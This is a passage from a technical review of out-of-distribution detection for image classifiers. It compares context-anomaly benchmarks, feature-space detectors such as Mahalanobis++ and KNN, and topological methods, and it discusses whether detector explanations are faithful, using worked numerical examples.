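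The same design would work for detectors that receive only an image. A researcher could cut out a runner and a car, and paste each into a picture of a track and a picture of a motorway. All four pictures would then be composites, and each object and each background would appear once in a familiar combination and once in an unfamiliar one. A detector could still use lighting that suits one combination better than another, but an odd-looking runner would not help it, because the same runner appears in both kinds of combination.

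### Subjects in the wrong surroundings

Mishra and colleagues created the CAAD benchmark to test whether detectors can tell if a subject fits its surroundings. It has about 23,000 generated images for training and 1,026 real photographs for testing, of which 547 are normal and 479 are anomalous. The 15 categories include sofas, boats, fires and people cycling.

The justification for CC-CLIP is a proof that if a network gives the same features to a runner on a track and a runner on a motorway, every later step must give both images the same answer, so one answer will be wrong. The proof is correct, but it does not show that real networks produce identical features for such images. Unmodified CLIP had an AUROC of 41.2% on the photographs. Reversing its scores would give 58.8%, which is above the 50% expected by chance, so its features may contain a little of the necessary information.

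CC-CLIP adds three small sets of trainable layers to CLIP, one each for the subject, the surroundings and the whole scene. During training, a penalty discourages the three resulting vectors from becoming similar. The method then combines them into one vector z and compares it with text descriptions of the object in a normal and an unusual place:

score = σ[ similarity(z, "unusual") − similarity(z, "normal") ]

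The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The user has to name the subject, which makes the task easier than finding an unspecified problem in a scene.

| Method | AUROC on real photographs |
|---|---|
| CC-CLIP | 80.2% |
| CC-CLIP, trained only on normal images | 70.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, a general vision-language model | 73.1% |
| AA-CLIP, the best CLIP-based rival | 61.5% |
| CRTNet, an earlier context-reasoning network | 61.4% |

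The 80.2% result relies on labelled examples of wrong combinations, which an ordinary OOD detector does not have, so the version trained only on normal images is a fairer comparison. Qwen2-VL, which had no training for the task, did better than that version, although its size makes it weak by current standards. A current multimodal model would be a useful baseline.

Separating subject and surroundings helped. AUROC was 63.2% with only the subject branch, 58.9% with only the surroundings branch, and 60.5% with only the whole-scene branch. But each branch still receives the entire image, so these figures do not show what a detector could achieve from a true list of subjects or places. One place may be more common among the anomalous photographs, so checking CAAD with pairing cycles would be useful.

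CC-CLIP also classified 97.2% of COCO-OOC images correctly, compared with 87.3% for an earlier method based on foundation models. On MIT-OOC, which has only 42 test images, it classified 40 correctly (95.2%). The earlier method's 90.8% does not correspond to a whole number of images out of 42, so the two methods may not have used the same unit of evaluation.

### Do generated images give the answer away?

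Photographs of wrong combinations are rare, so most researchers generate them, and a detector may then respond to traces of the generator. For the COinCO dataset, Yang and colleagues used an image generator to replace one object in each of 97,722 COCO images with an object of a random kind. This guards well against the problem, because every image was altered, whether or not the new object fit the scene. Three large vision-language models judged whether each new object fit in its location, in its size and with the objects around it. They agreed on 73,929 images, of which 64,879 were out of context, and their verdicts matched those of people in 95.1% of a sample of 1,000.

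Yang and colleagues then trained smaller models on these judgements and tested them on 2,000 unaltered COCO photographs. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 91.4% for location and from 52.6% to 83.2% for size. They conclude that the models had learned about context instead of traces of the generator. But the correct answer for every photograph was "normal", so a model that flagged only generator traces would have scored 100%. Real photographs of misplaced objects would be a better test.

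Using altered images on both sides does not remove every clue, because a generator may have more trouble blending a giraffe into a kitchen than blending in a chair. The same concern applies to the misplaced parts in the CoOD experiment. Liu and colleagues generated the normal and impossible versions from the same random starting point and removed pictures in which the part's appearance had changed substantially. This makes the pairs more similar, but the generator may still draw a part slightly more or less clearly when it is in an impossible place.

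STRANGE-Bench, the collection of 5,523 generated scenes by Gairola and colleagues, includes pairs of objects that never appear together in COCO's training images. In a test on an early version, people named the main object in 98.3% of simple scenes and 97.3% of scenes with such pairs, while the accuracy of a fine-tuned DINOv3 fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. Since people could still recognise the objects, poor rendering cannot explain most of the drop. But a detector might still respond to traces of image generation that people overlook.

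CAAD avoids some of these problems by training on generated images and testing on real ones, where traces of the training generator cannot help. Strong JPEG compression lowered CC-CLIP's AUROC by only 0.1 points and heavy blur by 2.8, so CC-CLIP is less likely to rely on fine pixel patterns. It could still respond to photographic style, since a picture of a sofa in a field is more likely to be staged than a picture of a sofa in a living room.

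### When an unusual scene is valid

CC-CLIP flagged a tent on the roof of an off-road vehicle, although people do camp this way, because its training images had not prepared it for the combination. Mishra and colleagues warn that what counts as a normal place for an object depends on culture and geography, so a system may raise more false alarms in regions with few training images.

No training set contains every valid combination. OCO's record is particularly strict because it includes the number of slots for each class. If training images produced "dog" in four slots and "cat" in two, an image with "dog" in five and "cat" in one counts as new unless that exact pattern also occurred. In the ImageNet-200 test, only 54.9% of ID images had a recorded pattern with several classes. OCO avoids many false alarms because it does not reject an image for having a new pattern. A detector that rejected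 such images would have to group similar patterns or require stronger evidence.

Unusual viewpoints cause a related problem for CoOD. On 104 ImageNet classes, a threshold that kept 95% of ID images accepted 10.0% of OOD images. When ObjectNet photographs of the same classes served as the ID images, keeping 95% of them required a looser threshold, which accepted 23.9% of the OOD images.

Because wrong combinations are rare, even a good detector may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 has a wrong combination, and a detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. Among 100,000 photographs, it flags 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 4,995 normal ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

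Whether a combination is wrong also depends on the system's purpose. Gairola and colleagues treat an object that appears alongside unexpected objects as a valid example that a model should recognise, while Mishra and colleagues treat a subject in the wrong surroundings as an anomaly. An animal classifier should still identify a cow on a beach, but a system that watches for escaped livestock should also raise an alarm.

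## Do these methods beat detectors that measure distance in feature space?

There is little evidence that they do. Among the methods that use network activity, the shape of feature space or object graphs, only *TopoAD* has been compared with a feature-space detector on OOD images, and it had already trained on other OOD images. The rest have mostly been compared with MSP or with no other detector. Feature-space detectors are simple and have improved since 2025, so a topological method has to outperform them to justify its extra computation.

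### Distance to a class average

The Mahalanobis detector reduces the training images to one mean feature vector μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which all classes share. The matrix describes how much features vary within a class, and in which directions. For a new image with feature vector f, the distance to class c is

d(f, c) = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The score is the smallest of these distances, and a large score suggests that the image is out of distribution. (Strictly, d is a squared distance.) Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where the class varies a lot.

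Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, with means at (−6, 0) and (6, 0). Within each class, the features are uncorrelated, with a variance of 9 for the first and 1 for the second.

| Image | Features | Ordinary distance to nearest mean | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 4 | 4²/9 = 1.8 | 1.8 − 2.2 = −0.4 |
| B | (6, 3) | 3 | 3²/1 = 9 | 9 − 9.8 = −0.8 |

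A is more suspicious by ordinary (Euclidean) distance. B is more suspicious by Mahalanobis distance, because members of the class fairly often lie 4 units from the mean along the first feature but almost never lie 3 units from it along the second.

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) describe an earlier variant for near-OOD images, the relative Mahalanobis distance. It subtracts the distance to a single cloud that contains all the training images:

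relative distance = smallest d(f, c) − d(f, all classes together)

In the example, the first feature has an overall variance of 9 + 36 = 45 and the second still has a variance of 1. Image B's deviation along the second feature adds 9 to both terms and cancels out, so B scores −0.8, the same as an image exactly at the mean of its class. The relative distance ignores the second feature because that feature does not help to separate the classes. Ignoring it removes noise, but also makes the method miss unfamiliar images that differ only in that feature.

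Müller and Hein's own method, Mahalanobis++, first divides every feature vector by its length. The vectors (8, 6) and (4, 3) both become (0.8, 0.6), so only the direction matters. The lengths would vary little if the classes really were bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance, but they varied far more in a SwinV2 network, a type of vision transformer. Without normalisation, images with short feature vectors got small distances whether ID or OOD. On the NINCO images, normalising reduced this network's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3%.

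Feature length also explains why a Mahalanobis detector can accept plain black images. According to Müller and Hein, images with little variation often produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors. With the SwinV2 network, the ordinary Mahalanobis detector failed on 10 of the 17 kinds of artificial image from Bitterwolf and colleagues, while Mahalanobis++ failed on none.

### Neighbours, residuals and class scores

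The k-nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) keeps the feature vectors of the training images, usually scaled to length 1. Its score is

distance from f to the k-th closest training vector

With k = 1, a single odd training image could make an unfamiliar image look normal. A larger k reduces this risk. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

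According to *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), the Mahalanobis detector is compact but assumes a particular shape for each class, while KNN assumes almost nothing but has to store its reference images. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis detector's class means and covariance matrix contain about 6 million numbers, or 25 MB. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) estimates that a search index of all the training vectors takes about 10 GB.

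KNN can also go wrong because of hubness, where a few training vectors lie unusually close to very many others, which makes OOD images seem close to the training data too. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes errors to a different group, the extreme training vectors, which can lie closer to near-OOD images than to typical ID ones. Its method moves each extreme coordinate back to a fixed limit, which lowered KNN's FPR95 on iNaturalist by 5.65 points with a ResNet-50. The paper classifies iNaturalist as near-OOD, while OpenOOD v1.5 classifies it as far-OOD.

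The energy score uses only the class scores z:

energy score = log[ exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K) ]

A high energy score means a familiar image, though some papers reverse the sign. Unlike MSP, the energy score depends on the overall level of the class scores. Class scores of 2, 0, 0 and 12, 10, 10 both give an MSP of 79%, but their energy scores are 2.2 and 12.2.

ViM combines this score with a distance. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary and measures the length r of whatever part of f lies outside them, called the residual. A constant α puts r on the same scale as the class scores:

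ViM = α × r − energy score

If the first feature in the example is the only main direction, image A has a residual of 0 and image B has a residual of 3. ViM can therefore flag B even if the classifier assigns one class a high probability.

### Near and far results on OpenOOD

Yang and colleagues tested 17 detectors, including their own. The averages in this table use only the near and far sets of OpenOOD v1.5.

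| Detector | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, near | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, far | Swin-B on ImageNet-1K, near | Swin-B on ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 79.8% | 78.3% | 81.8% | 89.2% |
| KNN | 79.2% | 80.2% | 74.5% | 89.9% |
| ViM | 74.1% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 95.0% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 73.2% | 82.6% | 85.4% | 95.4% |
| ComboOOD | 78.3% | 87.0% | 72.7% | 89.7% |
| CORE | 78.4% | 82.2% | 87.0% | 95.5% |

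These are AUROCs. ComboOOD adds a Mahalanobis score to a KNN score. CORE splits a feature vector into the part that points along the predicted class's weights and the remainder. It adds the energy score to a measure of how closely the remainder's direction matches that of training images in the same class.

On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector with normalised features did much better than energy on the far-OOD sets and much worse on the near-OOD ones. On ImageNet-1K, it did better on both. Whether distance detectors are weak on near-OOD images therefore depends on the network and the ID set.

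The difference between near and far OOD sets is larger in FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted at a threshold that keeps 95% of ID images. The following values are for Müller and Hein's SwinV2 network on ImageNet-1K, averaged over the same two near sets and three far sets.

| Detector | Near, FPR95 | Far, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.0% | 35.1% |
| Energy | 43.1% | 30.4% |
| KNN | 69.8% | 20.2% |
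| ViM | 63.1% | 17.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.8% | 22.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 61.1% | 20.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 46.7% | 13.3% |

Mahalanobis++ was by far the best detector on the far sets and second to energy on the near sets, where even energy accepted more than 40% of the unfamiliar images.

Detection is easier on CIFAR-10, which *TopoAD* and Topological Uncertainty used in their tests. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) lists KNN, one of the OpenOOD baselines, at 90.6% AUROC on the near sets and 93.0% on the far sets. OpenOOD's standard network for CIFAR is ResNet-18. A topological detector for small images should aim to beat these figures.

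Every known detector can still fail on OOD images that closely resemble the ID images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its OOD images from the ImageNet-1K validation set, so they come from the same source as the ID images. It tested 21 detectors on eight networks. On every network, a detector from the Mahalanobis family was the best or within 2.3 points of the best, but the lowest FPR95 for any combination of detector and network was 64.4%. This leaves plenty of room for better methods, including topological ones.

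### No detector leads everywhere

Müller and Hein measured the average FPR95 of each detector over 44 ImageNet networks. It was 34.9% for Mahalanobis++, 41.9% for ViM, 42.5% for the ordinary Mahalanobis detector, 48.9% for KNN, 52.7% for MSP and 53.0% for energy. Mahalanobis++ was the best detector for 30 of the 44 networks, but on a standard ResNet-50 its FPR95 was 52.0%, slightly worse than the 49.5% without normalising.

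Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern across three convolutional networks and two transformers. CORE had the highest average AUROC, at 84.9%, and came first in three of the five settings. ComboOOD had the highest score in both CIFAR-100 settings but scored only 71.2% on ImageNet-1K with a vision transformer (ViT), 16.5 points lower than with the ResNet-18. ASH, which assumes that most activations are zero, scored 36.8% on the same transformer, where that assumption is false.

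Yang and colleagues treat KNN's fall from 81.5% with the ResNet-18 to 44.8% with the ViT as a sign that it is sensitive to the network, but most of the drop came from using a small reference set with the ViT. KNN had all 50,000 training images as references with the ResNet-18, but only about 1% of ImageNet's training images, or 13 per class, with the ViT. When it had all of them, it scored 77.8% with the ViT. More references did not always help. With the Swin-B network, KNN scored 83.6% with 1% of the training images, 71.4% with 10% and 85.9% with all of them.

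Training matters as much as architecture. Müller and Hein tested two ResNet-50s, one with standard training and one with supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space.

| Detector | Standard ResNet-50, FPR95 | Contrastive ResNet-50, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 95.9% | 47.3% |
| KNN | 67.8% | 47.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 95.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 52.0% | 44.5% |

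The Mahalanobis detector was the best of these four on one network and useless on the other. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s, each trained with a different method.

Changing the ID set can also reverse the ranking of detectors. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* reports an average FPR95 of 29.2% for KNN and 37.9% for Mahalanobis, whereas Mahalanobis does better than KNN on average over Müller and Hein's ImageNet networks. Mondal and colleagues also conclude from earlier benchmarks that no detector is consistently best, and *SABRE* (2026) questions the common assumption that a good benchmark result will hold in use.

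A topological method could therefore beat KNN on one network and do worse than KNN on the next. Even a clear win over one detector on one network is weak evidence that the method is better in general.

### Verdicts change with the reference images

A feature-space detector also depends on which training images were available. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (Lee and Kang, 2026) measures this by drawing 200 new reference sets from the original one, sampling images at random with replacement and keeping the number per class fixed. It defines the instability of an image's verdict as the standard deviation of its score over the 200 draws.

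For a score that consists mainly of the ordinary distance to the nearest class mean, they derived an approximation:

instability ≈ (spread of the class in the image's direction) / √(number of reference images in the class)

Their detector includes a penalty as a second term, and this penalty is zero for many images. The formula explained 82% to 97% of the variation in instability on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and DermaMNIST, a collection of skin photographs.

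In the two-feature example, image A lies in a direction where its class has a standard deviation of 3, and image B lies in a direction where its class has a standard deviation of 1. With 100 reference images per class, the instability is 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B. If both scores are 0.3 away from the threshold, a new reference set would reverse the decision about 16% of the time for A and about 0.1% of the time for B. With 900 images per class, A's instability would fall to 0.1.

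Verdicts are least stable for rare classes. DermaMNIST has between 80 and 4,693 reference images per class, so if every class had the same spread, verdicts in the smallest class would be nearly eight times as unstable as in the largest. When Lee and Kang replaced each class's count with the average, the formula explained 28% of the variation instead of 92%.

They then compared 11 common scores with this instability. Nine of them, including the Mahalanobis, KNN, ViM and energy scores, tended to be higher for images whose verdicts were more stable. In the example, B also has the larger Mahalanobis distance and the more stable verdict. When they set aside the images with the highest Mahalanobis scores, the remaining verdicts were less stable than when they set aside images at random. The difference was 3.9% on CIFAR-100, 3.2% on ImageNet-1K and 13.1% on DermaMNIST.

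This is not a fault, because a detector should give a plainly unfamiliar image the same verdict with any reasonable reference set. A high distance is not a sign that the verdict is in doubt. Lee and Kang resampled only their own simple score, so their figures do not show how often the verdicts of KNN or ViM would change.

Topological methods also depend on which training images were sampled, since Topological Uncertainty computes its class averages from a finite number of them. Nobody appears to have resampled those images, so a small advantage over another detector could be partly luck.

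### What each method has been compared with

| Method | Compared with | Data | Saw OOD examples? | Judges | Extra model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topological Uncertainty (Lacombe and colleagues) | MSP | CIFAR-10 against four image collections and noise | No | One image | None |
| Standardised version and deep graph persistence (Girrbach and colleagues) | Class probabilities, Topological Uncertainty | Corrupted images of known classes | No | A batch | None |
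| Predictive topological uncertainty (Yeh and Yang) | Nothing | SVHN, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in grey | No | A batch | Bayesian version of the network |
| Average lifetimes (Datta and colleagues) | Nothing | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, MNIST against EMNIST | No | A batch | None |
| *TopoAD* | KNN and others | CIFAR-10 against Textures, SVHN and others | Yes, from CIFAR-100 | One image | Small network that combines the scores |
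| Visual Concept Networks (Ganguly and colleagues) | Its own variants | Two pairs of LSUN scenes | Yes in the main version, no in the other | One image | Detic object detector |

Lacombe and colleagues chose MSP as the baseline for Topological Uncertainty to test whether the whole network contains more information than its confidence alone. MSP is a fair baseline for that question but not for deciding which detector to use, because Mahalanobis and KNN also use more than the final probabilities and take little compute.

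Ganguly and colleagues list MSP, energy, Mahalanobis and KNN as existing detectors but do not run any of them on an ordinary network's features for their scene pairs. They compute a Mahalanobis score on the graph embeddings instead, so we cannot tell from their results whether the graphs are better than features.

Methods that evaluate a batch of images are most fairly compared with other batch tests. Yeh and Yang mention maximum mean discrepancy, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same source, but object that such tests don't account for how the images interact with the network. That objection applies to tests on raw pixels but not to tests on the network's features. It would be easy to run maximum mean discrepancy on the features from their experiment.

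Papers on non-topological detectors also leave out topological ones. *CORE* compares its method with 16 others, and *TriScore* (2026) compares its own with 15 on four ImageNet networks, but none of those detectors is topological. The part-based detectors OCO and CoOD were compared with standard detectors, but they use neither graphs nor persistent homology. Goibert and colleagues compared persistence diagrams with a Mahalanobis detector, but only on adversarial images.

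### Topological Uncertainty against a plain histogram

One later study does run Topological Uncertainty side by side with another detector that looks inside the network. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2023), in *HAct*, start from the same edge weights. They leave out the graph and the spanning tree, and count how many of the weights fall into each of a series of ranges:

h_k = share of edge weights in range k

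As in Topological Uncertainty, the detector then flags an image that is too far from the average for its predicted class. If it uses several layers, it flags an image that is too far from the average in any one of them.

For the comparison, HAct used only the final layer of two small networks of the kinds that Lacombe and colleagues had used.

| Test | Topological Uncertainty, AUROC | HAct, AUROC | Topological Uncertainty, FPR95 | HAct, FPR95 |
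|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST against Fashion-MNIST | 92.2% | 95.5% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Eight CIFAR-10 classes against the other two | 55.4% | 67.1% | 86.0% | 82.3% |

HAct performed best in both tests. The CIFAR-10 result is more useful because the images all come from the same source and differ only in class. Topological Uncertainty did little better than guessing on that test. HAct's histogram may have an advantage because it uses every edge, whereas Topological Uncertainty's spanning tree leaves most of them out.

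The comparison has weaknesses, though. HAct ignores edge weights below a cut-off, which Mondal and Sundaramoorthi say they tuned for OOD accuracy, whereas Topological Uncertainty has no such setting. Topological Uncertainty also did better than either method in the table when Lacombe and colleagues tested it on MNIST against Fashion-MNIST using the last two layers. Its weaker result here may therefore come partly from using only one layer.

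HAct's results on ImageNet-1K are a reason for more caution. With a ResNet-50, it reached an average AUROC of 99.98% and an FPR95 of 0.03% on four OOD sets, and accepted only 0.02% of the Places images as in-distribution. But many Places images show ImageNet classes. By Bitterwolf and colleagues' count, there are so many that an ideal detector of new classes would have an AUROC of only about 70% on Places. Other detectors also exceed this figure, but HAct's nearly perfect score suggests that it separated the datasets by something other than their classes, perhaps a difference in how the images were prepared.

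HAct is also not a feature-space detector, so the study does not show whether these methods beat detectors that measure distance in feature space. It does show that discarding the tree can improve the result, and that the tree is slow to compute. HAct was about 50 times as fast as the tree-based method on the final layer of a ResNet-50.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The experiment could start with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-200 and the OpenOOD near and far sets, after removing images of known classes from those sets. This cleaning affects how detectors rank as well as their error rates. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, it lowered the best FPR95 on all 11 OOD sets examined, by 0.7 to 25.1 points per set, and reduced the average from 22.6% to 12.2%.

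The final layer of this network connects 512 features to 200 classes. At the speed that Lacombe and colleagues report for a laptop, Topological Uncertainty would take about a quarter of a second per image on this layer, or less than seven hours for 100,000 images. Computing time is therefore no reason to avoid the comparison. The researchers should repeat it with a transformer and with at least one other training method, since either change can reverse the ranking.

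All detectors would use the same reference images and be tuned over the same number of settings. The tuning images need to come from collections that are entirely absent from the final test. Splitting one collection in half is not enough, because a detector that has learned to recognise the collection rather than novelty will do just as well on the other half (*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, 2026).

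The detectors should be compared twice, once with each limited to the time per image that KNN takes and once with no time limit. If a topological method wins only without the limit, that would justify writing faster software, but not yet using the method.

Each topological method also needs a control that measures the simplest thing it might be responding to.

| Method | Control | If the control does equally well |
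|---|---|---|
| Topological Uncertainty | Average size of the activations, and a histogram of edge weights | The spanning tree adds nothing |
| Average lifetimes of a group | Median distance between the features, and average distance to the nearest neighbour | The method measures spread |
| Concept graph | Number of kinds of object, and a plain list of them | The edges add nothing |

Each group of images in the lifetime test should have the same number of images and the same number of classes, and some groups should mix ID and OOD images in known proportions. The baselines would be the average KNN distance from the group to the training images and maximum mean discrepancy on the same features.

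Concept graphs need to be tested on scene photographs with checked labels, and the comparison should include only the version that trains on ID images. Detic was trained on outside data, so KNN should use CLIP features to offset that advantage.

A topological score could perform worse on its own and still be useful if it detects OOD images that the other scores miss. To test this, researchers could use ID images to put the topological and Mahalanobis++ scores on the same scale, add them, much as CORE adds its two parts, and compare the sum with Mahalanobis++ plus the relevant control. If the topological version has a higher AUROC on the near sets, and the difference persists when they redraw the reference images and retrain the network, the topology adds information that size, spread or counting does not. With 5,000 ID and 5,000 OOD images, an AUROC near 80% has a standard error of about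 0.4 points from sampling alone, so a half-point gain on one network would not be enough evidence.

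## Do these detectors explain their decisions correctly?

A detector without the best AUROC could still be useful if it explained why it flagged an image. Such an explanation is readable if a person can understand it, and faithful if it gives the real reason for the score. Concept graphs produce readable explanations, but in their published form these are probably often unfaithful. Topological scores can be explained exactly, but the explanations mean little to a person.

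### A true statement can be the wrong reason

Suppose a detector for dining rooms flags every photograph with more than ten kinds of object. It flags one with twelve kinds, including a surfboard, and the explanation names the surfboard. Editing the photograph shows that this explanation is wrong, because removing the surfboard leaves eleven kinds of object and the detector still flags the photograph. Most people would accept the explanation without this test.

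| Edit | Kinds of object | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | Yes |
| Remove the surfboard | 11 | Yes |
| Replace the surfboard with a vase | 12 | Yes |
| Keep the surfboard, remove a clock and a bowl | 10 | No |

Real detectors also depend on features that an explanation can miss. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions and tested 40 detectors on photographs that also contained ink marks or colour charts. The Mahalanobis detector had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. The explanation "There is ink on the skin" would be true for both colours, but it would leave out the colour, which affects the score.

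In another experiment, they added small squares to chest X-rays. When the classifier had learned from ordinary X-rays, in which the heart is bright, the Mahalanobis detector was better at detecting bright squares than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images, it became better at detecting dark squares. The score therefore depended on how much the square resembled the part of the image that the classifier had learned to use.

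A written explanation may be even less related to the score. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, examined a model that gives each video an anomaly score and a caption. When they told the model to ignore a person in a robbery video, the caption changed but the score stayed nearly the same. The new caption still mentioned that person.

Some papers use "faithful" to mean that an explanation is true of the image. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) calls its explanations largely faithful to the detector's decisions because they match the true type of anomaly in 73.8% of cases. But a detector can name the right type of anomaly and still have flagged the image for another reason. *AnomalyJev* (2026) notes that its measure of faithfulness does not penalise trivial answers, such as saying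 that something is wrong on the left of the image.

### Explanation by the nearest training graph

Ganguly and colleagues propose a way to explain decisions based on concept graphs. They convert the flagged image into a graph embedding, find the ID graph with the nearest embedding, and compare the two graphs. The connections that differ are supposed to show why the image is OOD.

This can work only if the embedding responds to those connections. Most of the embeddings they tested ignore the names of the objects by default. Suppose a flagged image contains a bed, a chair, a book and a clock, and all connections have the same weight. Each of these training images then has exactly the same embedding:

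| Objects in the training image | Connections that differ | Distance between embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Bed, chair, book, vase | 6 | 0 |
| Table, bowl, cup, fork | 12 | 0 |

When two training images tie for closest, the detector's choice between them is arbitrary, and so is the resulting list of differences. Ties would be common. Ganguly and colleagues had about 80,000 training images per category, so if each image contains between one and twenty kinds of object, at least 4,000 images in a category must contain the same number of kinds.

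Even if the embedding used the object names, the explanation would describe a different calculation from the one that produced the score. The nearest graph depends on distances between embeddings, while the score comes from a classifier or a one-class support vector machine. A connection can change the distance a lot without affecting the classifier's output. Ganguly and colleagues present clear explanations as one of the method's benefits but report no test of them.

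A plain list of objects would make a faithful explanation easier. Let x_i be 1 if object i is present and 0 otherwise, and let logistic regression learn a weight w_i for each object:

score = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_nx_n

Removing object i from the list changes the score by exactly w_i. This explains how the list leads to the score, but it does not correct mistakes in the list. If the object detector mislabels a kayak as a surfboard, the explanation will also name a surfboard as a cause.

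### Concepts learned from the detector

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) explain existing detectors in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal features. Their method learns these directions automatically, and people then name each one by looking at image regions that strongly match it.

1. Take the feature vector at each position in one of the network's convolutional layers.
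2. Multiply it by each of the learned concept vectors. The results are the concept scores.
3. Use a small network to reconstruct the original features from the concept scores.
4. Run the rest of the classifier and the OOD detector on the reconstruction.

If the concepts contain what the detector needs, the detector should work equally well on the reconstruction. Detection completeness measures this:

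completeness = (AUROC with the reconstruction − 50%) / (original AUROC − 50%)

An original AUROC of 90% and a reconstructed one of 82% give a completeness of 32/40, or 0.8.

Concept separability measures how much the concept scores differ between images that the detector accepts and images that it flags. If μ_a and μ_f are the average scores of the two groups and S measures the variation within them, then

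separability = (μ_f − μ_a)ᵀ S⁻¹ (μ_f − μ_a)

The groups follow the detector's decisions, including its mistakes, because the aim is to explain those decisions.

The experiment used five detectors and a classifier that recognizes 50 kinds of animal with 92.1% accuracy. Choi and colleagues first learned concepts meant only to preserve the classifier's answers. They then added training terms that reward accurate reconstruction, similar detection scores and high separability. They used COCO images as OOD examples in training and scene photographs from Places as the OOD test set for the results below.

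| Detector | Completeness, classifier concepts | Completeness, all terms |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.774 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.973 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.769 | 0.971 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.961 |

The first set of concepts preserved at least 97.7% of the classifier's above-chance accuracy but was much worse at preserving detection performance. Concepts that explain why a network classifies an image as a collie may therefore not explain why a detector labels the image in-distribution.

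The separability figures are harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues report improvement relative to the first set of concepts, so that set should score 0 by their formula. But for MSP, their table lists 0.694 for that set and 2.756 with all terms. Separability increased for every detector, but the size of the increase is unclear.

High completeness also does not guarantee that the concepts reproduce individual decisions. Here, two detectors rank two ID and two OOD images from most to least suspicious.

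| Rank | Original detector | Detector with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OOD image 2 | OOD image 1 |
| 2 | ID image 1 | ID image 2 |
| 3 | OOD image 1 | OOD image 2 |
| 4 | ID image 2 | ID image 1 |

Both detectors have an AUROC of 75%, so completeness is 1. But if each flags its top two images, they disagree on all four. To reduce this risk, Choi and colleagues penalise differences between the two scores for each image during training. Reporting how often the two detectors agree on new images would show whether the penalty works. Repeating the experiment with random directions instead of learned ones would also help, because a flexible reconstruction network might recover much of the information from those too.

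The method ranks the concepts for each predicted class by their Shapley values. A concept's Shapley value is the average increase in completeness when it is added to every possible set of the other concepts. Suppose completeness is 0.6 with concept A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 0.8 with both. A adds 0.6 on its own and 0.4 when B is already included, so its value is 0.5. B adds 0.4 on its own and 0.2 when A is already included, so its value is 0.3.

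For images classified as collies, the top concepts for the energy detector were "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". The detector wrongly accepted one Places image that scored as high on "furry dog skin" as real collies do. The high score suggests a reason for the mistake but does not prove that the fur caused it. Editing the fur out of the image would be a more direct test. Choi and colleagues call a user study the ultimate way to evaluate explanations, but they did not run one.

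### CODE and missing patterns

If a network classifies an image as a bird but the image shows no wings, tail or beak, there is reason to doubt the classification. *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification* (Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a detector called CODE. For each class, CODE learns four or six small filters that each respond strongly to one place in the training images. The filters are not trained to find specific parts such as beaks, so people have to inspect what they have learned.

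Let h be a filter's strongest response anywhere in a new image, and let μ and s be the mean and standard deviation of that strongest response across training images of the class.

pattern score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h − μ)/s))

confidence = sum over classes of [ p(class) × average pattern score of the class ]

The explanation highlights the patterns of the predicted class that score above a threshold, such as 0.3, and shows a typical training example of each. An average response scores 0.5. If the responses follow a bell curve, about 20% of ordinary training images score below 0.3 on any one pattern. With four independent patterns, about 59% of these images would lack at least one, so a single missing pattern is weak evidence that an image is out-of-distribution.

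The explanation also leaves out part of the score. Suppose the classifier gives "bird" 60% and "airplane" 40%, and their patterns average 0.2 and 0.7. The confidence is 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.40, so 70% of it comes from the airplane patterns, but the user sees only the bird patterns. Xu-Darme and colleagues consider this sufficient because it keeps the explanation short. But the other classes matter for detection, since using only the top class in their own tests lowered the AUROC on far-OOD images for ImageNet from 84.4% to 77.3%.

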